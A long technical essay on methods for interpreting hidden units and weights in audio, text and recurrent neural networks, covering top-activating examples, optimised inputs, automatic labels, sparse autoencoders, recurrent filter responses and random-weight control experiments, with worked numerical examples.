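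The frames only help the reader, since the network receives no images at this stage. They can make a label more convincing than it should be. For example, a picture of a stadium suggests "cheering crowd", but the unit might respond equally to the roar of a waterfall. For recognising everyday sounds, an earlier layer was more useful than the last hidden layer. On 2,000 environmental recordings in 50 classes, a classifier using the earlier layer's activations reached 74.2%, compared with 63.8% for the last hidden layer.

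A more basic problem is that the top clips describe only the extreme end of a unit's behaviour. Suppose a unit receives input from three earlier units that detect whistles, singing and alarms, with weights of 2, 1.2 and 1. Each detector has the value 5 when its sound is present and 0 otherwise. In a collection of 10,000 clips, in which no clip contains more than one of these sounds, the unit's activations might be:

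| Sound | Clips | Activation per clip | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistles | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Singing | 600 | 6 | 3,600 |
| Alarms | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | 8,980 | 0 | 0 |

Whistles make up only 2% of the clips that activate the unit and about 3% of its total activation, but the ten clips that activate it most are all whistles, so it looks like a whistle detector. If the collection contained no whistles, it would look like a singing detector. Drawing clips from the whole range of activations would reveal all three sounds.

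Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this dependence on the data in a language model. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given unit of the last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages described historical events and gave their dates, and those from novels described characters handling objects.

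Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single units, but in only 14% of the random sets. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of units. The average unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. A clear theme among a unit's top examples is therefore no evidence that the network uses that unit in particular to represent the theme.

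Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so a different group of sentences lies at the far end of the same direction in each collection.

They recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets. They also looked beyond the top examples by dividing each unit's activations into five equal groups and counting how often common words appeared in each. In a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, still far more than chance would produce. Some units have a consistent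 meaning, but one dataset isn't enough to identify them. The equivalent check for an audio unit would be to rank clips separately in collections of music, speech and environmental sound.

### Inputs optimised to activate a unit

Instead of searching through recordings, one can construct an input. The search starts from random noise x and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the unit's activation h:

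x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

The weights stay fixed, and the result is an artificial sound or image. Erhan and colleagues use this method for deeper layers.

In *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2017) studied SampleCNN, a network whose filters cover only two or three values each. Three samples at 16 kHz limit the frequency resolution to about 5,300 Hz, so a Fourier transform of the first-layer weights would show very little. They therefore optimised inputs of 729 samples, or about 46 milliseconds, for filters in every layer, even the early ones. They plotted the spectrum of each optimised input and sorted the spectra by peak frequency, as one would for first-layer weights.

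Separate networks were trained for music tagging, spoken commands and acoustic scenes. In all three, the filters' peak frequencies followed a roughly logarithmic scale, similar to the mel scale, although the networks received only raw samples. The music network had more low-frequency filters than the speech network. The filters for acoustic scenes were the most concentrated at low frequencies and had the simplest spectra, probably because those recordings consist mainly of traffic and warning sounds.

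Each spectrum shows one input that works well for a filter, and a different starting noise may lead to another. More importantly, the network may process such an input differently from a real recording. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this difference can be in image networks. The researchers added a small circuit to a trained network, including a classifier that recognises optimised images with 99.49% accuracy. For photographs, the circuit passes on a unit's normal activation. For optimised images, it substitutes the activation of an unrelated unit, so optimising an input for a unit that detects feathers can produce a picture of a doughnut. This method could change the pictures for the whole last layer while reducing accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

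In a second network, extra units made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the accuracy. The extra units stay at zero for ordinary images and become active only at the unusually high activations that optimisation reaches.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified network, Inception-V1. For each class, they optimised an image for the output unit and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that 1 was typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 was typical of two photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0. In these layers, the activations for an optimised cat image and a cat photograph differed about as much as those for photographs of an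 aeroplane and a cat. The similarity rose only in the last third of the layers.

They also prove that one can infer little about the rest of a unit's behaviour from the inputs that produce its highest and lowest activations. For example, two audio units might both have their maximum activation of 10 for the same 1 kHz tone and their minimum of 0 for silence, but one might have an activation of 9 for speech and the other 1. You couldn't distinguish the units using the optimised inputs alone.

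The matched-filter argument for first-layer weights avoids this problem because it assumes a weighted sum and limits the length of the input vector. Geirhos and colleagues instead let each input value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the digit example. Under that limit, even a linear unit with two or more inputs is unpredictable.

They recommend combining optimised inputs with real examples, and using optimised inputs to find hypotheses rather than confirm them. They also propose their similarity test as a routine check for new methods. The test would work for audio without modification, by comparing the activations for an optimised waveform with those for recordings that activate the same unit. A bad score is a reason to distrust the method, but the test cannot prove a method reliable.

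### Units that respond to an absence

Top-activating clips and optimised inputs are both chosen for high activations, so they tend to miss whatever lowers a unit's activation. The simplified onset detector, for example, responds to energy in the current frame and to quiet before it. A drum hit that raises the three bands from 0 to 5 gives a sum of 15, but one that raises them from 4 to 5 gives only 3. A list of top clips would contain many drum hits, and a listener could easily overlook the silence before them. In the first layer, the negative weights show that the quiet matters, but deeper units have no weights applied directly to the input that could be inspected in the same way.

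In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) use the term "encoded absence" for cases where adding a concept to the input lowers a unit's activation. To see how common such units are, they took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the final layer of several image networks and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. The patch was either taken from an image region that gave the unit its lowest activation or, for comparison, random.

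In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with the least activating patch. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the average fell from −0.14 to −0.18 with a random patch and to −0.24 with the least activating one. Random patches also disturb the image, so the much larger drop with the least activating patch in the first two networks shows that the patch's content matters. Some units seemed to help separate similar classes. One responded to features of border collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

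The simplest remedy is to look for inputs that minimise the activation as well as inputs that maximise it. The search has to use the weighted sum before the nonlinear function, because a ReLU removes the difference between an irrelevant input and a suppressing one.

Hesse and colleagues also adapt attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input raises or lowers an output. Researchers normally apply these methods to images of the class they want to explain, but a concept whose absence matters does not appear in those images. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute the attribution for images of other classes.

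This mattered in practice in a test with skin images, where every benign training image contained a coloured patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction stopped the network from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but the network still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. It correctly classified only 17% of malignant images that contained a patch. This rose to 43% when the correction also covered the patch's absence.

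### Automatic labels and how to test them

Listening to clips for thousands of units takes too long, so researchers have automated the labelling. *AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) uses an audio captioning model to describe every clip in a collection. For each unit, a language model then summarises what the captions of the most activating clips have in common, and does the same for the least activating clips. The method deletes any point that appears in both summaries. This removes descriptions such as "clear sound" when all the recordings are clear, because they don't help identify what the unit responds to. A second version labels each unit with the concept from a fixed list whose similarity to the captions best matches the unit's activations across all clips.

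Each output unit corresponds to a known class, so Wu and colleagues could check the fixed-list labels for these units. They did this in three audio networks that recognise the 50 classes of environmental sound. The labels were correct for all output units in the most accurate network, but for only 76% and 58% of those in the other two. They attribute the difference to the recordings that the two less accurate networks misclassify.

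Hidden units have no correct labels to compare against, so Wu and colleagues rated the labels for 120 units themselves, after workers on an online platform had produced unsatisfactory results. On a scale from 1 to 5, the summaries scored 3.49 and the fixed-list labels 3.24. The raters judged only whether a label fitted five top-activating clips, so the scores don't test the rest of the unit's behaviour. The labels are also limited to what the captioning model can describe.

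The method can also estimate how many units have no common theme. Wu and colleagues sorted the caption sentences into 11 groups and called a unit interpretable if at least four of its top clips shared a group. The proportion of uninterpretable units fell from the early to the deep layers in the network that learned from labels throughout, but stayed about the same in a network that learned mostly without labels.

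Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a test on new inputs with SIEVE, a method for image networks. SIEVE first discards units without a strong preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median. It then takes the 20 images that activate each remaining unit most strongly, crops them to the most active region and sorts the crops into clusters, so that one unit can receive several labels. Finally, an image generator produces new pictures from each proposed label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original images did.

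For unit 162 of a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the first label and 98% for the second, so only the second passed the test. On ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method. Part of this advantage arises because SIEVE drops labels with below-average rates before it computes the final average. Without the verification step, its average was 72.9%, still 15 points above CLIP-Dissect's.

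A high activation rate shows that a concept is enough to activate the unit strongly, but other concepts may do so too. For the unit in the table, "whistle" would pass with a rate of 100%, since whistles are the only clips above its 99th percentile, and the test would miss the singing and the alarms. The rate also depends on the generator. It averaged only 75.5% on a network trained on satellite images, which look unlike the generated pictures. An audio version would need a generator that produces realistic sounds, but synthetic signals like those of Choi and colleagues would be enough for simple labels such as a pitch or an onset.

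### Sparse autoencoders on speech and audio models

If single units respond to several unrelated things, it may help to describe a layer in terms of something other than its units. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) gives the usual explanation for such units, the superposition hypothesis that a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to recover these directions. It rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

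*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a common version to look for features related to a speaker's age, gender and accent in codecs, networks that compress audio. It computes

z = TopK(W₁(h − b), k) and ĥ = W₂z + b

Here h is the vector of activations for one short frame of sound. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which gives z, the list of features. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible.

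Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts, with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The first unit is active for both A and C, so its top clips may mix the two. Now suppose an autoencoder has learned exactly these directions, with b = 0 and k = 1. For the activations (0.6, 0.8), the scores for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. TopK keeps only C, and the reconstruction is exact. For (3, 0), the scores are 3, 0 and 1.8, so TopK keeps only A.

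In the same example, if A is present with strength 3 and B with strength 4, the activations are (3, 4) and the scores for A, B and C are 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder represents this as C with strength 5, again with a perfect reconstruction, although C is not present. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the features are the ones the network uses.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. Some features responded to particular events, such as laughter, whispering or environmental noise. More than half of the features stayed consistent across training runs with different random starting values. The others depended at least partly on the autoencoder's starting values, so reading them as properties of the speech model would be risky.

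Aparin and colleagues had to remove 19% to 27% of the features to erase a concept. They describe this as effective separation, but it also means that a concept usually doesn't correspond to a single feature. A feature named "laughter" after the clips that activate it most may carry only a small part of the information about laughter.

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relies less on listening. It fits linear maps from the features to measured pitch, loudness and spectral centroid, a rough measure of brightness. This gives features a definite acoustic meaning, but only in terms of properties chosen in advance. A good fit also shows only that the features contain this information. Aparin and colleagues went further and changed feature values inside Whisper while it ran, which reduced false speech detections by 70% with almost no increase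 in word errors.

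## Hidden activations in recurrent networks

An activation in a recurrent layer can depend on everything the network has received so far, rather than on a fixed stretch of the input as in a convolutional layer. The same sound may therefore produce different activations at two moments in a recording, so a unit's input weights describe only part of what it responds to.

### A state carried from step to step

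A simple recurrent layer, hₜ = tanh(Uxₜ + Whₜ₋₁), carries its state forward through the recurrent weights W. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, compare this layer with the two most common gated designs. A long short-term memory (LSTM) unit keeps a separate memory value, the cell state c:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ and hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

Here gₜ is a new candidate value between −1 and 1. The forget gate fₜ, the input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the unit computes at every step from the input and the previous activations. A forget gate of 1 keeps the whole cell state, and 0 erases it.

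A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state. Its update gate zₜ mixes the old activation with a new candidate h̃ₜ:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ

A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.

### The frequency response of one recurrent unit

Without the nonlinear function, a single unit with one input computes

hₜ = ahₜ₋₁ + wxₜ

Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself gives hₜ = w(xₜ + axₜ₋₁ + a²xₜ₋₂ + …). The unit therefore acts as an infinitely long filter with weights w, aw, a²w and so on, but a plot of its input weights shows only w.

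To find the frequency response, let the input be the wave xₜ = e^(iωt). The frequency ω is in radians per step and runs from 0 to π, which corresponds to half the sampling rate. Once the effect of the starting state has faded, the activation is the same wave multiplied by a constant, hₜ = He^(iωt). Inserting both into the equation and dividing by e^(iωt) gives

H = aHe^(−iω) + w, so H = w/(1 − ae^(−iω))

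With w = 1 and a = 0.9, the gain |H| is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 at zero frequency. At ω = π, the factor e^(−iω) is −1 and the gain is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so the unit is a low-pass filter. With a = −0.9, the two gains swap and the unit becomes a high-pass filter. Both units have the same input weight, so the Fourier procedure for first-layer weights would give them the same flat response. The derivation holds only for a between −1 and 1. The online notes *Recursive filters* explain that the filter is unstable outside that range.

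Puckette (2006) shows in *One-pole low-pass filter*, a page of an electronic music textbook, that the power falls to half at a frequency of about 1 − a radians per step when a is close to 1. For a unit with a = 0.9, this frequency is about 0.1 radians per step, or 255 Hz if the network takes 16,000 samples per second. Many recurrent speech networks instead take one spectrogram frame every 10 ms. There, the same unit mainly passes changes slower than about 1.6 cycles per second, and "frequency" means how fast the energy in a band rises and falls.

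### Two units that resonate

Two coupled units can pick out a frequency in the middle of the range. Suppose the first unit has the activation h and the second has the activation k:

hₜ = −0.9kₜ₋₁ + xₜ and kₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁

Neither unit feeds back to itself, but together they give hₜ = −0.81hₜ₋₂ + xₜ, which has the frequency response 1/(1 + 0.81e^(−2iω)). The gain is 0.55 at both ends of the frequency range and 5.26 at ω = π/2, which is 4 kHz for 16 kHz sampling. After a single click, the first unit's activations are 1, 0, −0.81, 0, 0.66 and so on. This pattern resembles the four-weight filter (1, 0, −1, 0), but it decays and continues indefinitely. It comes only from the connection between the units.

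For any other frequency ω₀, the recurrent weights are

W = r × [cos ω₀, −sin ω₀; sin ω₀, cos ω₀]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. At each step, this matrix rotates the pair of activations by the angle ω₀ and shrinks it by the factor r. The closer r is to 1, the longer the ringing and the narrower the passband. The formula in *Recursive filters* gives a bandwidth of about 537 Hz for r = 0.9 and 51 Hz for r = 0.99. A convolutional filter would need roughly 300 weights to resolve 51 Hz, while the pair needs four recurrent ones.

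*Dynamic Analysis and an Eigen Initializer for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) shows that larger linear layers can be separated in the same way, into one-step filters along the eigenvectors of W. An eigenvector is a pattern across the hidden units that W only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. The angle of a complex eigenvalue gives the frequency at which the pattern oscillates, and its size determines how long the pattern persists. *Oscillatory State-Space Models* (2024) uses the sizes of the eigenvalues to check whether a linear layer is stable. Reordering the hidden units does not change the eigenvalues, so they are easier to compare between networks than a picture of W. They do not show how strongly the input excites each pattern or whether the output depends on it.

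Designers can also choose the frequencies. *Frequency-Based Reservoir computing* (2026) builds the recurrent layer from two-unit oscillators, ordered from lowest to highest frequency, and randomizes only the input weights. A plot of this layer would look like a sorted filterbank, even though the layer was not trained.

Linear recurrences also have limited memory. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) studies how well they can reproduce an input from K steps earlier. The recurrence acts as a filter, a sum of terms of the form b/(1 − ae^(−iω)), each concentrated around one frequency. With 90 terms and a delay of 450 steps, the filter matches the target only within a limited range of frequencies and is zero outside it. A layer like this can retain a slowly changing signal for a long time but loses most of a broadband one.

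### What nonlinearity and gates change

With a tanh, the unit hₜ = tanh(0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) no longer has one frequency response for all inputs. A constant input of 0.01 brings it to about 0.097, a gain of 9.7, which is close to the linear value, but a constant input of 1 brings it to only 0.95. The size of the input also changes the length of the unit's memory. Around a steady activation h, each step multiplies a small disturbance by 0.9(1 − h²), which is 0.89 for the weak input and 0.08 for the strong one. A disturbance therefore takes about 20 steps to fall below a tenth of its size with the weak input and one step with the strong input.

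A fixed point is a state that stays the same from step to step. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), researchers commonly locate a network's fixed points and approximate its behaviour around each with a linear system, but fully understanding such networks remains an open problem. The eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix W don't always show how a network will behave. In *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019), networks trained to produce a 30 Hz oscillation after an input pulse developed some eigenvalues above 1 in size during training. Such eigenvalues would make the state of a linear network grow without limit, but a function like tanh keeps it bounded.

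In an LSTM, the forget gate takes the place of a. If it stayed at 0.9, the cell would be the low-pass filter derived above. A GRU with its update gate fixed at 0.1 would be the same filter with a tenth of the gain. Real gates change at every step, so a cell may hold its content through one sound and drop it at the next. A plot of the gate over time, unlike a fixed frequency response, shows how much of its old state the cell keeps at each step.

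### Traces on text

An activation trace plots a unit's value at every step alongside the input. It shows when the unit becomes active, how long it stays active after the event that seems to have triggered it, and when it resets. Text is a convenient test case because a reader can see what the network has just received.

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured each character of a text by tanh(c), where c is the state of one LSTM cell. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the line break. Other cells were active inside quotation marks or comments, and one became more active as code was indented more deeply. The quotation cell stayed active through passages of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only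 100.

These cells are a small selection. In a 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimates that about 5% of cells have an interpretable role. He gives no criterion for "interpretable", so the figure is informal. It also counts only cells that can be interpreted individually.

The networks' predictions are separate evidence that they retain such information. Karpathy and colleagues compared an LSTM with a statistical model that uses only the last 20 characters. The LSTM was much better at predicting line breaks in the novel, which come about every 70 characters, and brackets in the code. For closing braces, its advantage was largest when the opening brace was up to about 60 characters back, and slowly shrank at longer distances. The LSTM must carry this information somewhere in its state, but the comparison does not show that its predictions use the cells in the pictures.

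Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept nearly all of their previous value at each step. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1. In the first layer, most gates were usually between these values, and the researchers could not explain why.

A heat map with a row per cell and a column per step shows many traces at once. In *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network*, Carter, Ha and colleagues (2016) made one for the 500 cells of an LSTM that generates pen strokes. They flipped the sign of cells that were mostly negative, then reordered the rows to put similar traces together. This revealed groups of cells that followed the direction of the pen, its position on the page or the moments when it lifts. Carter and colleagues suspect that a group of cells is more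 informative than any single cell in it.

### Memory in speech recognisers

In *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* (2016), Tang, Shi and colleagues compared LSTM and GRU networks that had up to six recurrent layers of 512 units and took a spectrogram with 40 frequency bands as input. They first plotted the distribution of values in 50 randomly chosen cells per layer over 500 utterances. Most LSTM values were near zero and a few were large, while most GRU values were near −1 or 1. They concluded that an LSTM represents information through large values in some cells, while a GRU spreads it across many cells, in the contrasts between their values.

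Part of this difference follows from the equations. An LSTM cell whose gates stay near 1 can add almost 1 to its state at every step, so the state can reach 10 or more, while a GRU state stays between −1 and 1. The conclusion about distributed information is plausible, but histograms of single cells cannot show how information is shared among them. Testing the conclusion would require probes on groups of cells.

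Tang and colleagues also used t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map, to plot the path of the whole cell vector through an utterance. The LSTM paths were much smoother than the GRU paths, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the LSTM has longer memory. The GRU paths became smoother in higher layers.

Smoothness is indirect evidence of memory, because a slowly changing input also produces a smooth path. In their third experiment, Tang and colleagues tested memory more directly by inserting a segment of noise into the speech and plotting the resulting change in every cell. The noise affected some LSTM cells almost until the end of the utterance, even in the last layer, but its effect on the GRU lasted only a few frames.

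A shorter memory may suit this task, since speech sounds are brief. With four layers, the GRU network had a word error rate of 9.32%, compared with 9.67% for the LSTM. Tang and colleagues then changed the last LSTM layer to update its cells after computing its output, as their GRU does. That layer's path became less smooth, and the network's error rate fell to 9.10%. The change affected more than memory length, so the improvement may have another cause.

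### Gates and cells in speech synthesis

In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) studied a network that turns a description of a text into acoustic values every 5 ms. They averaged the forget gate activations across its 256 LSTM units and plotted the average over time. It peaked at the boundaries between phonemes (individual speech sounds) and declined steadily within each phoneme.

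The input already marks the phoneme boundaries, as Wu and King point out, so this pattern doesn't necessarily show that the network discovered phonemes. The input also includes each frame's position within its phoneme, and the steady decline may just reflect that number. It is also odd that the forget gate peaks at the boundaries, because a high value retains the old state, and one might expect a network to clear its memory when a new sound begins.

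They also searched the 256 cells for the one that best matched the first mel-cepstral coefficient, one of the acoustic values the network has to produce, and found that cell 120 had a correlation of 0.9 with it. Picking the best of many slowly changing traces inflates the correlation. If the traces were unrelated to the coefficient and an utterance contained only ten independent values, the best of 256 would typically reach about 0.8, and with 40 independent values a little under 0.5. A spoken sentence usually has several dozen phonemes, so the 0.9 is probably not due to chance. But because the network has to produce this coefficient anyway, it is not very surprising that one of its cells follows it.

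To find out which gates matter, Wu and King trained further networks, each without one component. In listening tests, 74.3% of judgements favoured the full LSTM and 20.3% favoured the version without forget gates. Removing the input gate, the output gate or the direct connections from the cells to the gates made no significant difference. A simplified unit with only a forget gate had half as many recurrent parameters as the full LSTM and did about as well. Good synthesis is therefore possible without an output gate. But because each network was trained from scratch, its remaining components could learn to compensate for the missing one, so the original network may still have relied on its output gate.

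### Elapsed time, loudness and scattered information

A slowly changing activation is easy to over-interpret. The unit hₜ = 0.99hₜ₋₁ + 0.01xₜ, where x is the loudness of each 10 ms frame, only averages loudness over time. When a steady sound of loudness 1 begins, its activation climbs from 0 to 0.63 after one second and 0.95 after three, so it could be mistaken for a timer or for a unit that gradually recognises a melody. A high correlation with loudness doesn't show that a unit tracks loudness, either. A unit that counts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 while the loudness goes 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 has a correlation of 0.98 with it.

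Simple changes to the input can distinguish these explanations. Playing the same recording at half the volume should change a loudness trace but not a timer. Adding silence before the recording shifts a timer relative to the melody, while a unit that responds to the melody should stay aligned with it. Sometimes a unit does track elapsed time, like the cell whose value fell steadily along each line of text. Karpathy describes another cell whose value changes steadily between double brackets, and tentatively suggests that the network uses it to estimate how soon the brackets will close.

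The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network has not stored something because no trace shows it. Suppose one unit has the activation L + s and another has L − s, where L is the loudness and s changes from −1 to 1 once a certain word has occurred. With loudness values of 2, 7, 4 and 9, and the word occurring before the third step, the traces are:

| Step | First unit | Second unit | Half the difference |
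|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

Both traces mostly follow the loudness, but half their difference gives the stored fact exactly. Karpathy calls his own readings "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and its information is mostly distributed across units.

It can therefore be better to plot combinations of units. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that in text classifiers with hundreds of hidden units, the hidden state moves mostly within a few dimensions. In networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative, the state typically moves along a line of stable fixed points as the network reads each word. Its position on that line can summarise the evidence so far, even if no single unit does.

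### Small networks with every weight in view

Larger networks might be hard to explain just because they have so many weights. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, tests this with recurrent networks and transformers that have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The best-studied are recurrent ReLU networks that have to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

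For sequences of two numbers, two hidden units are enough. ARC built a version by hand that is always right:

- input weights: 1 and −1
- recurrent weights: −1 from each unit to itself and 1 to the other
- output weights: the first unit minus the second for position 1, and the reverse for position 2

For the sequence (3, 5), the activations are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The output scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly selects the first position. The trained network of this size has ten parameters and follows the same scheme with less tidy numbers. ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the trained network's weights alone, very close to the measured rate.

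The network for sequences of ten numbers has 16 hidden units, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. After rescaling the units, ARC found that units 2 and 4 (counting from 0) form a nearly separate circuit. Unit 2 has an input weight of almost zero, and adds up the previous activations of both units. Unit 4 takes the current number and subtracts that same sum. For the numbers 2, 5 and 3, the activations are:

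| Number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is always the largest number so far, and unit 2 holds the same value one step later. Someone who looked only at the input weights would conclude that unit 2 does not respond to the input, while its trace alone might be mistaken for a timer's, because a running maximum never falls.

ARC traced three more units in this way. Each computes the maximum of the earlier numbers minus the current number, though two of the units leave out one of the earlier numbers. The researchers extended the idea to build a network by hand, which has 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built network. The largest network that ARC considers more or less understood has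 32 parameters.

ARC's standard is that an explanation should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from the weights, at least as precisely as running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. Readers of the release made further progress by a looser standard. One comment, which opens *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, fitted the recurrent input to four units with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest. The fit accounted for 99.2% of the variance, but the commenter had not examined ten of the other units. Another reader in the same discussion found that the hidden state moves along a spiral and that the output weights convert the spiral's angle into a position. That reader also reports that removing almost any part of the network sharply reduced its accuracy, so the unexplained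 units do contribute. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described the models as uninterpreted.

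## Control experiments for weight plots

ARC could compare its small recurrent networks with ones it had built by hand, so it knew what a right answer looked like. Most weight plots have no such reference, but they can be compared with a control, which is the same plot for a network that has learned nothing or has learned something else. If a feature appears in both plots, learning the task is not needed to explain it.

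### Sorting random filters

One control is to apply the six-step Fourier procedure to 64 filters with 256 random weights each, as in the speech recogniser of Golik and colleagues before training. At 16 kHz sampling, the transform has about 128 separate frequencies up to 8 kHz. If the weights are independent normal numbers, the power at each frequency follows an exponential distribution with the same mean, and it exceeds x times that mean with probability e⁻ˣ.

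Every filter has a highest value among its 128, and that peak is about equally likely to fall at any frequency. Sorting the filters by peak frequency therefore lines up the bright spots from one corner of the image to the other, creating a diagonal that looks like a filterbank. On average, the k-th peak lies at k/65 of the frequency range, so the diagonal is a straight line in hertz with steps of about 123 Hz.

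The spots are also fairly bright. The lowest of n exponential values is on average 1/n of the mean. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the other n − 1 values start afresh from there, and the next lowest is on average 1/(n − 1) higher. Adding up all the steps gives the expected maximum:

1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1

For n = 128 the sum is 5.4, so the peak is about 7 dB above the mean power. If the plot scales each row to its own maximum, every row's peak gets the brightest colour.

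A noise row lacks the dark surroundings of a real band-pass filter. Its second-highest value is on average 4.4 times the mean, less than 1 dB below the peak, and about eight of its 128 values, scattered over the whole range, lie within 3 dB of the peak. The usual 3 dB bandwidth can miss this difference because a noise peak is about as narrow as the filter's length allows. A better measure is the share of a filter's power in its strongest tenth of frequencies, which is about 33% for noise and close to 100% for a narrow band-pass filter.

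The peak frequencies of white-noise filters do not cluster at low frequencies either. Of 64 random filters, 32 should peak below 4 kHz on average, with a standard deviation of 4. In the trained recogniser, 50 did, which is 4.5 standard deviations above that average. Its filters started from random weights, so the clustering came from training.

The control has to go through the same processing as the trained filters. Smoothing random weights with the five-sample average before the transform puts most of their peaks below 3.2 kHz, so they cluster at low frequencies like the trained filters.

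Short filters are harder to tell from noise. Ten weights give only six frequencies (0, 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8 kHz), and a random filter's spectrum peaks at each of them about one time in six. Padding spreads the inner peaks over neighbouring frequencies, but many of those at 0 and 8 kHz stay exactly in place because the spectrum is symmetric about those two frequencies. The first-layer filters of wav2vec 2.0 also have ten weights, so their wide passbands, even spacing in hertz and frequent peaks at 0 Hz and 8 kHz are not evidence of learning, since random filters would show all of these features too.

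Neuroscientists can get the same artefact when they sort cells by the time of their strongest activity. In *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum*, a study of rats performing a memory task, the researchers shifted each neuron's recording by a random amount of time and repeated the analysis. The peaks clustered more towards the start of the waiting period in the real data than in the shifted data. The researchers also compared the order of the peaks between trials of different lengths, and found that the two orders were unrelated in the shifted data.

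Putting the weights of each filter into random order is a suitable control because it keeps their values but destroys the frequency content. A random circular shift is no use for filters, since it changes the phases of the transform but not the magnitudes. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* used both kinds of control on cell activity. Shifting each cell's activity left its oscillations intact, so the second control put each cell's time steps into random order before sorting.

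### What an architecture does without training

Some architectures respond selectively to frequency whatever their weights are. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied a unit that slides one filter over its input, squares each result and adds up the squares. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the input, the unit's activation for a sound is proportional to

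Σₖ |Fₖ|² |Xₖ|²

where Fₖ and Xₖ are the Fourier values of the filter and the input. For a fixed total energy Σ|Xₖ|², the best input puts all of it at the frequency where |Fₖ| is largest. That input is a pure tone, and its phase does not matter.

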